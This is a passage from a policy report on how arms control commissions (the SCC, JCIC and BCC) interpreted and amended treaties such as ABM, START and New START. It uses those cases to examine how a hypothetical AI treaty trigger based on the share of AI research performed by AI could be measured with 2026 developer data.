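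Congress objected during the talks. Section 232 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1995 provided that an agreement that would "substantively modify the ABM Treaty" would bind the United States only if the president used the constitutional treaty power, which requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run*, which opposed the administration's plans, quotes the provision. Congress was responding to a dispute about a vague term, but the term it enacted was vague too. The legislators who settled the act's final wording acknowledged that views varied widely on which changes were "substantive".

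The following year's act was more specific. It described a test as an ABM test if the target exceeded a speed of 5 km/s or a range of 3,500 kilometres, the same figures the negotiators were using. It also required a Senate vote on any demarcation agreement with stricter criteria. In 1996 the administration conceded that the emerging agreement on slower interceptors would be a substantive change, but suggested that Congress had already approved it by putting those figures into law.

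The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) supplied part of the legal basis. The department concluded that both houses could pass ordinary legislation authorising the president to agree to substantial changes in an arms control treaty. It noted that Congress had approved the 1972 Interim Agreement by joint resolution, and that the Senate's own 1988 condition allowed a new interpretation by statute. This was a serious argument about procedure but a weaker one for the claim that Congress had already consented, because the target figures were only one part of the agreements. In March 1997 the administration promised to submit the demarcation texts to the Senate.

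The two branches also fought over which countries were now parties to the treaty. After 1991, several Soviet early warning radars and an ABM test range were outside Russia, and Russia was building another radar in Belarus. If Russia were the only successor, that radar would be outside its national territory and would break the same siting rule as the Krasnoyarsk radar had. A memorandum negotiated by the SCC alongside the demarcation texts made Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joint successors to the Soviet Union and redefined "national territory" as their combined territory. They would share one ABM deployment area.

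The administration maintained that the succession memorandum restored the original bargain as closely as possible. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Legislative Provision Regarding ABM Treaty* (1996) argued that presidents had traditionally settled which new states inherited a treaty, and that the ABM Treaty would continue between the United States and Russia even if no other state joined. Many in Congress replied that the memorandum gave rights and duties to states that had not held them before and changed the territory the treaty covered. Some critics worried that the new parties would side with Russia against amendments the United States might propose.

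The Senate won this argument by using its power over an unrelated treaty on conventional forces in Europe. In May 1997 it consented to changes to that treaty on the condition that the president, before completing the agreement, certify that he would submit any agreement on ABM succession to the Senate. The administration lacked the votes to remove the condition. Clinton (1997) gave the certification the same day in *Message to the Congress on Conditions to the Flank Document*. It covered any agreement that would add parties to the ABM Treaty, change its geographic scope or modify the meaning of "national territory". In *Message to the Senate on Conditions to the Flank Document*, Clinton (1997) still insisted that the succession memorandum made "no substantive change".

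The administration had a respectable case on succession alone, because the old treaty needed some such arrangement to keep working. But the Senate had the better case on the whole package, because the duties to exchange data and give notice of tests were plainly new. The ban on space-based theatre interceptors looks more like an application of the old rule, since the administration defended it by explaining that nobody could distinguish them from space-based ABM interceptors, which the treaty already prohibited.

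The 3,500-kilometre line is harder to classify. The treaty left "strategic" undefined, so the parties could reasonably define it, and the word might refer to whatever long-range missiles the two countries had at the time. But in 1972 they had counted a 1,400-kilometre missile as strategic. If that precedent set the word's meaning, the first statement removed a limit on defences against missiles with ranges between 1,400 and 3,500 kilometres.

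### Why the agreements never took effect

The demarcation texts could take effect only together with the succession memorandum, which all five governments had to ratify or approve. Clinton decided to wait until Russia's parliament had approved START II, a 1993 treaty on further cuts in nuclear weapons, before sending the package to the Senate. By mid-1999 Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had set a deadline and was threatening to put conditions on other treaties, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The White House End Run (Again) Around the Senate*.

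The Russian parliament approved START II in April 2000, and Russia ratified the 1997 ABM agreements the same year, but Clinton still did not submit the agreements to the Senate. By then his administration was asking Russia for a further amendment to allow a limited national missile defence with a site in Alaska. He may also have expected to lose the vote. Thirty-four senators could have blocked the package, and opponents wanted to use the debate to attack the whole ABM Treaty. If the Senate had rejected the succession memorandum, opponents could have argued that the treaty no longer had a second party.

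The older rules were still causing difficulties in the treaty's last year. According to NTI, a Pentagon review group warned in July 2001 that planned tests might violate the treaty, partly because they would use ABM and non-ABM radars together, a kind of joint operation that the 1978 definition had addressed. President George W. Bush announced on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the treaty. The withdrawal took effect six months later, and Russia abandoned START II the next day.

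### What made 1978 different

The SCC's 1978 text also went a little beyond interpretation, but no senator forced a vote on it. Its main part explained when a test counted, and the parties still had to apply that explanation in light of Article VI.

The 1997 texts went further because they settled the Article VI question for a class of weapons. A slower interceptor that met the conditions would be "deemed" not to have a forbidden capability, whatever it could actually do. The parties tried to limit the damage by agreeing that the first statement did not amend the 1978 definition. That was accurate, but many systems would no longer have been judged against that definition.

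Politics made at least as much difference as wording. The 1978 text was still classified in 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 1997 negotiators, by contrast, were deciding the future of expensive American programmes in full view of a Congress whose majority distrusted the treaty. The fight over Reagan's reinterpretation had also taught senators to guard their role. Before the talks began, the legal scholar David Koplow had predicted in *When Is an Amendment Not an Amendment?* (1992) that the next major conflict between president and Congress would be over changes to arms control treaties.

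The two cases suggest that a commission's text will probably pass as interpretation if it explains how to apply words already in the treaty, keeps the same parties and territory, and adds or removes only minor duties. It is much more open to challenge if it exempts a class of systems that the treaty arguably covers, or creates substantial new obligations. Even a modest text may fail if enough legislators oppose the treaty and can withhold something the president needs. For the invented AI treaty, an agreed way of counting research hours would be fairly close to the 1978 case, while an exemption for certain kinds of AI system would be closer to the 1997 case.

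The Senate drew on this experience when it considered New START in 2010. Its Foreign Relations Committee approved a draft resolution under which any additional limit on missile defences, including one agreed in the BCC, would need the Senate's consent as an amendment. The president would also have to consult the committee's leaders before the BCC met to consider a proposal for additional measures. Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Justice Department office that had written the 1996 opinions, called these and related provisions "extraordinary" in Lawfare's *New START, Missile Defense, Treaty Amendments* and was surprised that the White House had accepted them.

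## The START and New START commissions, 1991 to 2026

While the SCC argued over missile defences in the 1990s, the JCIC handled START, and its work was mostly quieter. It discussed, for example, how an inspector could recognise a dummy missile and where to measure the height of a shelter for a railway missile launcher. The work was quieter partly because relations between Washington and Moscow had improved, and partly because the negotiators had written a different kind of treaty, which left the commission fewer large questions to settle.

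### What the negotiators changed after SALT

The SALT I negotiators had left "heavy" undefined, but the New START protocol opened with 90 numbered definitions, according to the U.S. State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* (2010). One limited air-launched cruise missiles to types flight-tested from an aircraft or deployed on a bomber after 31 December 1986. The negotiators chose that date to exclude the Tomahawk, a sea-launched missile that the United States had tested from an aircraft before then.

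They also defined two versions of a weapon as "distinguishable" if the other side could tell them apart by their functional and external differences taken together. The other side would use its satellites and, if those left doubt, its inspectors. If the functional difference was not visible, the owner had to add an external one.

Neither START nor New START defined "strategic offensive arms", although the phrase appears in both treaties' full titles. New START instead listed what it limited: ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles, their launchers and warheads, and heavy bombers with their nuclear weapons. The missing definition would matter only if somebody built a strategic weapon that was not on the list.

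The other big change was inspections. Under SALT the two countries had relied on national technical means, but START allowed 28 inspections a year and New START allowed 18. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported New START, argued that this was no real reduction because ten of the 18 could each check what had previously taken two visits, and inspectors had only 35 Russian sites to cover, compared with 70 in four countries under START. Inspectors could answer many questions on the spot, and they took the rest to the commission.

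START also had a procedure for urgent compliance concerns. Under the JCIC protocol, as published by the U.S. State Department, a government could ask for a special session. The other side had seven days to reply and could delay the proposed date by at most ten days. The session could last no more than 30 days. The request could propose a remedy, such as a visit to the suspicious site, but the other government had to agree to the visit.

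### Changing a protocol without an amendment

The SCC could revise the dismantling procedures it had written, but START and New START gave their commissions a more general power to change the treaties' technical protocols. Article XV(2) of New START covered protocol changes "that do not affect substantive rights or obligations under this Treaty". When such a change became necessary, the parties had to agree on it through the BCC, "without resorting to the procedure for making amendments" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

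The treaty didn't define "substantive" or appoint anyone to judge whether a change was substantive. In practice the two governments decided together, since a change needed both commissioners' signatures. Each government also had to satisfy its own lawyers and legislature. In the United States, the executive branch judged first, and the Senate could object if it noticed the change and thought it important enough. In its 2010 fact sheet for the New START debate, the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation cited some JCIC agreements as examples of harmless changes. One dealt with notices about rescheduled activities, and another let diplomats meet inspectors at the airport.

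The BCC invoked Article XV(2) in three of its numbered agreements:

- In October 2015 it replaced a sentence in the protocol so that the yearly discussion of missile test data could take place in the first 120 days of the year instead of the first 65.
- In April 2017 it rewrote two entries in the list of American radiation detectors. It also added that any inspector's detector that proved able to measure anything except neutrons had to leave the country.
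- In October 2017 it adjusted the periods for two data reports so that one would end on 5 February 2018, the day the treaty's limits took effect.

Of the three, the detector rule comes closest to a substantive change because it gave the host country a new ground for rejecting equipment, while the other two changed only dates.

If the BCC had cut the yearly number of inspections at missile and bomber bases from ten to five, the change would clearly have been substantive rather than technical, because it would have halved an important right. Giving the host an extra day to take inspectors from the airport to the site would have been harder to classify, because the host could use a simple scheduling change to move missiles. To decide whether a change is substantive, the parties have to consider how a dishonest government could exploit it.

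### The JCIC at work

In April 1993 the JCIC agreed how inspectors counting missiles would recognise training models, the dummy missiles that crews practise on. The eighth statement in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements* lists how the models differed from real missiles, by type. A Trident training model had a hole at least 25 millimetres wide, drilled through the casing of the first-stage motor into the inert propellant. A Minuteman II or III model had a triangular notch at least ten centimetres high in one of its nozzles. These were good markers because they were easy to see and nobody would put them in a missile meant to fly.

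Seven years later the commission interpreted the phrase "disabled beyond repair", which START applied to heavy bombers. The parties agreed that it meant any condition that, "in the judgment of the possessing Party", ruled out repair and prevented the aircraft from flying safely to an elimination site. Under the same statement, the bomber still counted until the owner had eliminated it under the normal procedures, including inspection. An owner would therefore gain little by lying, and the parties did not need to agree on how badly damaged a bomber had to be.

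Sometimes a delegation just explained its wording. Russian notifications described some old missiles as "rendered inoperable by cutting", and in 1996 the Russians clarified that this meant cutting through the fuel tank. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002) records that the Americans were then satisfied that such missiles counted as eliminated.

The same documents record a disagreement that the commission left unresolved. The United States still had 26 first stages of the old Minuteman I missile. They had the same dimensions as the first stages of the Minuteman II and III, so the Americans marked them with decals. Russia accepted that the Minuteman I was a "former type" under the treaty but still maintained that it was a Minuteman III. The Americans called this illogical but noted that it had no practical consequences, since the treaty did not limit the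 number of either missile in storage.

The dispute over warhead covers was more serious. Inspectors could look at the front of a missile to check that it carried no more warheads than declared, but the inspected country could cover the warheads to protect secrets. By 1997 Russian inspectors were unhappy with what they could see of the Minuteman III. The Americans began loosening the cords on the soft covers so that the fabric draped over each warhead. This was meant to show the warhead's rough size and that there was no empty space under the cover. The Americans thought this should settle the dispute.

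But arguments over covers continued. In 2005 the Americans demonstrated the covers used on Trident II submarine missiles, and in 2014, after START had expired, the BCC agreed on how to check that the Americans were still fitting them the same way. The hosts would measure twice from the top of the cover to the top of the third-stage motor while inspectors watched. The average had to be within three centimetres of 23 centimetres for one kind of cover and 24 centimetres for the other. The Russians could then see whether the fit had changed, though not what was under the cover.

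### The BCC at work

The State Department described the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) as closely modelled on the JCIC, and at first it dealt with equally minor matters. New START gave an inspection team four hours after arriving at the host country's airport to hand over certain notices. Arrival could mean the moment the plane landed, the doors opened or everyone was indoors. The BCC's *Joint Statement Number 1* (2011) specified that the four hours began when the team reached the airport room where the host examined its equipment. The inspection report would record that time.

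The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *New START BCC Plenary Statements* (2013) contains an even looser interpretation of the treaty's words. Before inspectors examined a submarine missile, the host had to display the missile's identification number "directly on" the launcher. The two delegations agreed that the host could put the number on a stand or cone next to the hatch. That is not an ordinary meaning of "directly on", but neither side had a reason to object, because the inspectors only needed to know which missile they were looking at. The interpretation was secure mainly because both sides agreed on the rule's purpose.

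In 2012 the commission did more technical work on telemetry, the test data whose encryption had caused trouble under SALT II. START had required both countries to share this data from nearly all their tests. New START's limits didn't depend on it, so the negotiators required each country to share it from the same number of launches, at most five a year.

The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) set out how each side would demonstrate its recordings and playback machines. A second agreement, made the same day, required the data to cover the flight from ignition of the first-stage motor, normally until the command to separate the device that carries the warheads. If the missile went out of control before then, the data could stop one second later, or sooner if the signal was lost. A third agreement let each country buy the other's playback equipment, and its annex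 listed the American machine's keyboard, mouse and two cables.

Agreement Number 4, from September 2012, addressed inspectors' worry that someone might tamper with the radiation detectors they stored in sealed containers in the host country. It let inspectors bring equipment to check the seals, but only models that both countries could buy commercially. They could use it only at the airport, with an escort present. The host had 30 days to accept or refuse the equipment and had to explain any refusal.

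Each year the delegations also decided how many launches to share data on. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* hardly changed from year to year. Each of the eight decisions from 2012 to 2019 set the number at one launch per side, the smallest exchange possible short of none, and let the country that had conducted the launches choose which one. The arrangement worked smoothly, probably because neither side had much to lose by it.

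The published numbered texts give a rough idea of how much each commission produced.

| Kind of text | JCIC | BCC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 56 by October 2009 | 8, from 2012 to 2017 |
| Joint statements | 35 by July 2001, plus a separate series on site boundaries | 2, both from April 2011 |
| Yearly decisions on telemetry | None needed | 8, from 2012 to 2019 |

The U.S. Department of Defense lists the first 55 JCIC agreements and withholds only the third, a correction to geographic coordinates. A leaked diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009) contains the 56th, which dealt with the end of American monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory, about six weeks before START expired. The boundary series is in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements (“S” Series)* (2002). The two BCC statements are in the index of the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New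 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START)*.

The BCC had fewer years of normal work than the JCIC, only two parties, and a treaty that already incorporated many of the JCIC's solutions, so its shorter list does not mean that it was less effective.

### Weapons that the definitions did not cover

Article V(2) of New START gave a party the right to raise the matter in the BCC when it believed that "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging. A new *kind* of arm had strategic range but did not fit the treaty's definitions. It differed from a new *type*, which was a new model of something the treaty already defined, such as another ICBM, and was automatically subject to the limits.

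Article V(2) was weaker than it looks because, as the U.S. State Department explained to the Senate, either party could already raise any question in the BCC, and the clause only added emphasis. The American negotiators had also declared that non-nuclear weapons of strategic range would not count as a new kind of strategic offensive arm if they fell outside the treaty's definitions. If Russia challenged such a weapon, the United States would have to try to resolve the issue in the BCC, but it would not have to delay deployment in the meantime.

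START had dealt more firmly with the risk that a country would test a large new missile with one warhead and add more later. For some new types of missile, it set a minimum number of warheads to count. According to the treaty text on the website of Equipo Nizkor, a human rights group, the minimum was 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down. For a missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and a lightest tested warhead of 150 kilograms, that is 800 divided by 150, or 5.33, so the missile would count as carrying at least five warheads.

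The negotiators knew that this might not make sense for a missile with a "fundamentally new design" of front section, so they left that case to the JCIC. They also included an interim rule that applied until the commission agreed, so a government could not avoid counting its warheads by prolonging the discussion. Article V(2) of New START had no interim rule, so delay usually did little harm to the weapon's owner.

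The question became practical in March 2018, when President Vladimir Putin announced several new Russian weapons. Two of them, the Sarmat and the Avangard, fitted the treaty without much trouble. The Sarmat was a new heavy ICBM. The Avangard was a manoeuvring glider carried by an existing ICBM, the RS-18. This was the missile better known in the West as the SS-19, which the Americans had complained about in 1975. Russia showed the Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019.

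The Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile launched from the ground, but New START covered cruise missiles only as weapons for heavy bombers. The Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo, and the treaty did not mention torpedoes.

The two governments eventually largely agreed that New START did not cover the two weapons. On 6 February 2026, the day after the treaty expired, the American representative at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva complained that it had constrained neither weapon and that Russia had tested both in the previous few months. The Russian representative replied that the treaty did not cover them automatically and that including them would have required "a full-scale renegotiation". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces both speeches.

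Russia's reply was partly right. The BCC could decide whether existing provisions applied to a new weapon, but it could not affect substantive rights and obligations, which a limit on nuclear torpedoes would clearly have done. Such a limit needed an amendment and another ratification, but two willing governments could have added a short paragraph without renegotiating the whole treaty. The obstacle was that Russia described these weapons as compensation for American missile defences and did not want to limit them without getting something in return.

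### The converted launchers and bombers

New START limited each country to a total of 800 launchers and heavy bombers, including those not deployed. A country could meet the limit by destroying them or by converting them so they no longer had a nuclear role. The United States disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines, which removed 56 launchers from the count, and converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons.

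When the limits took effect in February 2018, the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers. Russia said it could not confirm that the 56 tubes could no longer launch missiles or that the 41 bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. It also objected that the United States had left out four silos used for training. Russia therefore put the American total at 901, which was 101 over the limit.

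Russia complained that the changes looked reversible. The United States had removed equipment from the submarine tubes and closed them, but the tubes were still there, and a converted B-52H still looked much like the nuclear version. The United States answered that its procedures met the treaty's requirements and that the treaty did not require conversions to be permanent.

The Americans had the better argument about whether conversion had to be permanent. When a country converted the first weapon of a given type, it had to exhibit the result. The State Department's analysis explained that inspectors would later use the features they had seen to check that the country had not reconverted other weapons of that type. Those checks would have had little purpose if reconversion were impossible.

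Russia had a stronger case in asking for proof. A country that leaves a weapon largely intact should expect the other side to want to inspect it closely, but the American interest in protecting submarine and bomber secrets was bound to make that difficult. Under the SCC's 1974 dismantling procedures, the test was whether reactivating a launcher would be substantially quicker than building a new one. A similar test might have given the BCC something to measure. Without one, the delegations argued over how thoroughly a weapon had to be disabled to count as "incapable".

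The dispute was still open when the treaty ended, and Russia listed it in Geneva among its reasons for having suspended the treaty. The dispute was probably not a major cause of the suspension, because in February 2021, three years after making the complaint, Russia agreed to extend New START for five years without changing its text.

### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and it defined "range" carefully. A cruise missile's range was the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. Russia and the United States never seriously disagreed about this definition, but they could not settle whether one Russian missile complied with the treaty.

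In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile of prohibited range. Russia said it did not know which missile the United States meant, and in late 2017 the United States publicly identified it as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but put its maximum range at 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a 9M729 canister and launcher to journalists and foreign officers. The United States dismissed the display because looking at a missile's canister does not show how far the missile can fly.

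Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, had explained the American case in November 2018. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed land launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then tested it at shorter distances from a mobile one. He said Russia had used the two kinds of test to develop a mobile missile of forbidden range, though no single test had shown a mobile launch at that range. Russia denied this.

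The Special Verification Commission met in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve the accusations. The INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the commission could not send anyone to look at the missile before positions hardened. Each delegation could only repeat what its own government had told it, and the Americans did not want to reveal how they had tracked the flights. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

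Some of Russia's counter-accusations did involve wording. Russia argued that the American missile defence site in Romania used launchers that could also fire banned cruise missiles, and the United States replied that it had never tested the launchers on land for that purpose. A commission might have worked on that question, but redrafting terms could not settle the dispute over the 9M729, which required evidence that both sides would accept.

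### How the BCC stopped

The two countries paused New START inspections early in 2020 because of the pandemic. By June 2022 the United States was ready to resume them. On 8 August Russia declared all its inspectable sites temporarily exempt from inspection, using a clause of the protocol meant for exceptional cases. It complained that its inspectors could not easily reach the United States, while American inspectors could reach Russia, because sanctions had closed the usual air routes and made transit visas harder to get. The United States maintained that it would have let Russian inspectors in.

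The BCC existed to solve practical problems like this, and the delegations planned to meet in Cairo from 29 November. Russia postponed the session the day before it was due to open, and the BCC did not meet again. By then the two governments were on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine, and Russia had little interest in reopening its missile bases to American inspectors.

At the end of January 2023, the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying with New START, citing its refusal to allow inspections and the failure to hold the BCC session. These findings were unusually simple because they did not depend on interpreting a difficult term. On 21 February, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, and the suspension took effect a week later.

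New START allowed a party to withdraw with three months' notice but had no provision for suspension, so Russia relied on general international law and argued that the United States had committed a material breach. It based much of its case on the preamble, which mentioned mutual trust, indivisible security and the link between offensive and defensive weapons. Russia said the United States had abandoned these principles by supporting Ukraine and expanding its missile defences. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia's argument was weak, since the preamble set out the treaty's general aims and the United States was keeping to its actual limits. But no court could settle the dispute, and Russia was boycotting the only treaty body in which the parties could have discussed it.

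The United States retaliated in stages. In March 2023 it withheld its half-yearly data, after checking that Russia would do the same. From June it stopped sending most notifications, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and stopped providing telemetry. American officials pointed out that withholding telemetry was consistent with the treaty, which required the parties to exchange it only for the number of launches agreed in the BCC. The BCC was no longer meeting, so there was no agreed number.

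The limits on warheads and launchers lasted longer, because they applied whether or not the commission met. Both countries announced in 2023 that they would keep to them. An AI treaty whose duties began only after a commission declared the trigger met would be more like the telemetry exchange, since a party could block those duties by staying away from the commission's meetings.

The United States again could not certify Russian compliance in the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did too. The United States had not accepted when New START expired on 5 February 2026. The next day, Russia told the Conference on Disarmament that the two countries no longer had any legal or political obligations under the treaty.

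No successor to New START was ready, so for the first time since 1972 the two countries had no standing commission for a treaty limiting their nuclear arms. The American representative in Geneva proposed a new agreement that would cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal. The Russian representative asked whether the Americans had brought an official invitation to negotiate, and said multilateral talks would have to include Britain and France.

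## What an AI research automation trigger would have to measure

The invented clause under which duties begin when "AI systems perform most of the work of AI research" would already have needed interpreting by the autumn of 2026. AI developers were publishing figures on how much of their research their own models did, and these ranged from well below half to far above it.

### The published figures

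Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the highest figure. Infobae reported that, according to an October securities filing, Claude made over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Code is easy to count but a poor guide to how much research gets done. tokenfeed reported that Anthropic thought an eightfold rise in output almost certainly overstated the real gain. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in 2025 that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

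In September Anthropic also tried to measure "how much of AI R&D is performed by AI itself", a phrase from its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that nearly matches the sample trigger. The company estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though people still supervised the work. Campbell (2026) also reports the 26 percent figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so outsiders have to trust both the company and its models. It also chose to report how much of the work AI led, although its question was how much AI performed.

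In its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, without help. That was up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models.

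OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company produced earlier figures of this kind. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If most of those tasks failed, the success rates are too high. Researchers also decide which tasks to hand over, which is a bigger problem for the trigger. If a team gives agents half of its tasks and they finish 46 percent of those, the agents have completed only 23 percent of the team's tasks.

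METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures ability instead. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people took, that it completed with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

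Time horizons are measured largely on software tasks and at a success rate of one in two, which would be low for an employee. The measure is also expensive to keep up to date. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. A time horizon also does not show how much research AI is doing, because a developer may have a very capable model but use it for very little research.

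A treaty could still use time horizons if the parties chose a length. If the trend continued, a horizon of 27 hours would reach a 40-hour working week in about two months and a 160-hour working month in about nine. Choosing a month instead of a week would therefore delay the start of the treaty's duties by about seven months.

The developers also published counts of hours. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. These counts are a poor measure of how much agents and people achieved, because an agent can waste an hour on a failed approach or do in an hour what would take a person a day.

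| Measure | Latest figure | Main weakness | "Most of the work"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code contributions at Anthropic | Over 90% by Claude, September | Much of the code may have little value | Yes |
| Hours worked at Anthropic | 6 agent hours per employee hour (86%), August | Covers the whole company, not just research | Yes |
| Hours worked in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1 agent hours per human hour (76%), August | Counts running time, not results | Yes |
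| Monitoring training runs at OpenAI | 79% success, October | One kind of task | Yes, for this task |
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI | 46% completed unaided, October | Leaves out tasks people kept | No |
| R&D work led by Claude at Anthropic | 26%, August | Anthropic's own models did the rating | No |
| Code for serving models at OpenAI | 25% success, October | One kind of task | No, for this task |
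| METR's time horizon | Up to 27 hours, November | Measures ability, not use | No answer |

If the trigger had counted research hours at any single developer, the duties would have begun around June 2026, when agents' running time in OpenAI's research organisation overtook people's working time. If it had counted only work that AI led, the August figure would still have been well short of the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If Todd is right, the choice between the two measures would change the start date by about a year.

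### What counts as research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. The research group Epoch AI divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them.

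OpenAI sorted its agents' output by these phases. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August output had grown greatly in every phase, notably in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. OpenAI also stated that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. The small share alone doesn't prove that people did most of the planning, since a plan can be short.

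The trigger is probably met if "AI research" covers all six phases and the parties count hours, but probably not if it means choosing problems and designing studies. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November test in which six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted tasks from Epoch's own work and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

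Some evidence suggests, however, that AI would soon meet a definition based on judgment. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. People may choose worst at these difficult points, so the result might not hold for research decisions in general.

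### Tasks or value

Any measure of AI's share of research also depends on what the parties count. Suppose people at a laboratory run 100 experiments a year, and AI agents start running another 900 quick ones that nobody would have paid a person to do. AI then performs 90 percent of the experiments, although most of what the laboratory learns may still come from the 100 that people run.

The fraction of work done by AI is informative if it is measured against a fixed list of tasks, such as the jobs that researchers did in 2024. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog went a bit too far in calling the fraction relatively useless on the grounds that having AI changes what work a company does. A fixed list avoids that problem, but it would age quickly, and the parties would have to decide when to update it.

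If the trigger measured the value of research work, low-value tasks would add little to the total, but nobody has a good way to measure that value. Most experiments fail, and a laboratory may not know for a year which one mattered. Dividing the credit would be harder still when a person had the idea and an AI agent made it work.

Another difficulty, which OpenAI points out, is that the tasks AI does worst will take up more of researchers' time as automation spreads. If the parties measured AI's share of the work by how researchers spend their time, the work might still look mostly human even as AI did more of what used to be research.

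### Assistance or leadership

The sample trigger does not specify whether AI "performs" work that a person directs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, most of which had nothing to do with AI research. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. AI performed most of that work if "performs" means carrying it out, but not if it means directing it.

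Over the six months to July, people also had to steer OpenAI's agents, intervening at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The parties need to say how many interventions make a task count as human work. If one is enough, AI's share falls sharply.

Human approval may become a weak test as the volume of work grows. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A developer could require a person to approve every result and argue that people were still doing the research, even though nobody had time to read most of it. A commission that relied on approval would have to check what the approval involved.

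### Speed of the whole process

Instead of measuring shares, the parties could ask whether AI has made research faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks on the question, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. METR concluded, with high uncertainty, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

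The calculation behind this used an index of model capabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. A trigger set at "twice as fast" would therefore have been roughly met at Anthropic but not across the industry.

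Even the meaning of "twice as fast" is uncertain. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A rise from 80 to 90 percent on a test may be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 40 to 50. Anyone who claims that progress has doubled in speed has to assume that the units are equal. The figures also disproportionately reflect work that computers can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not be as general elsewhere.

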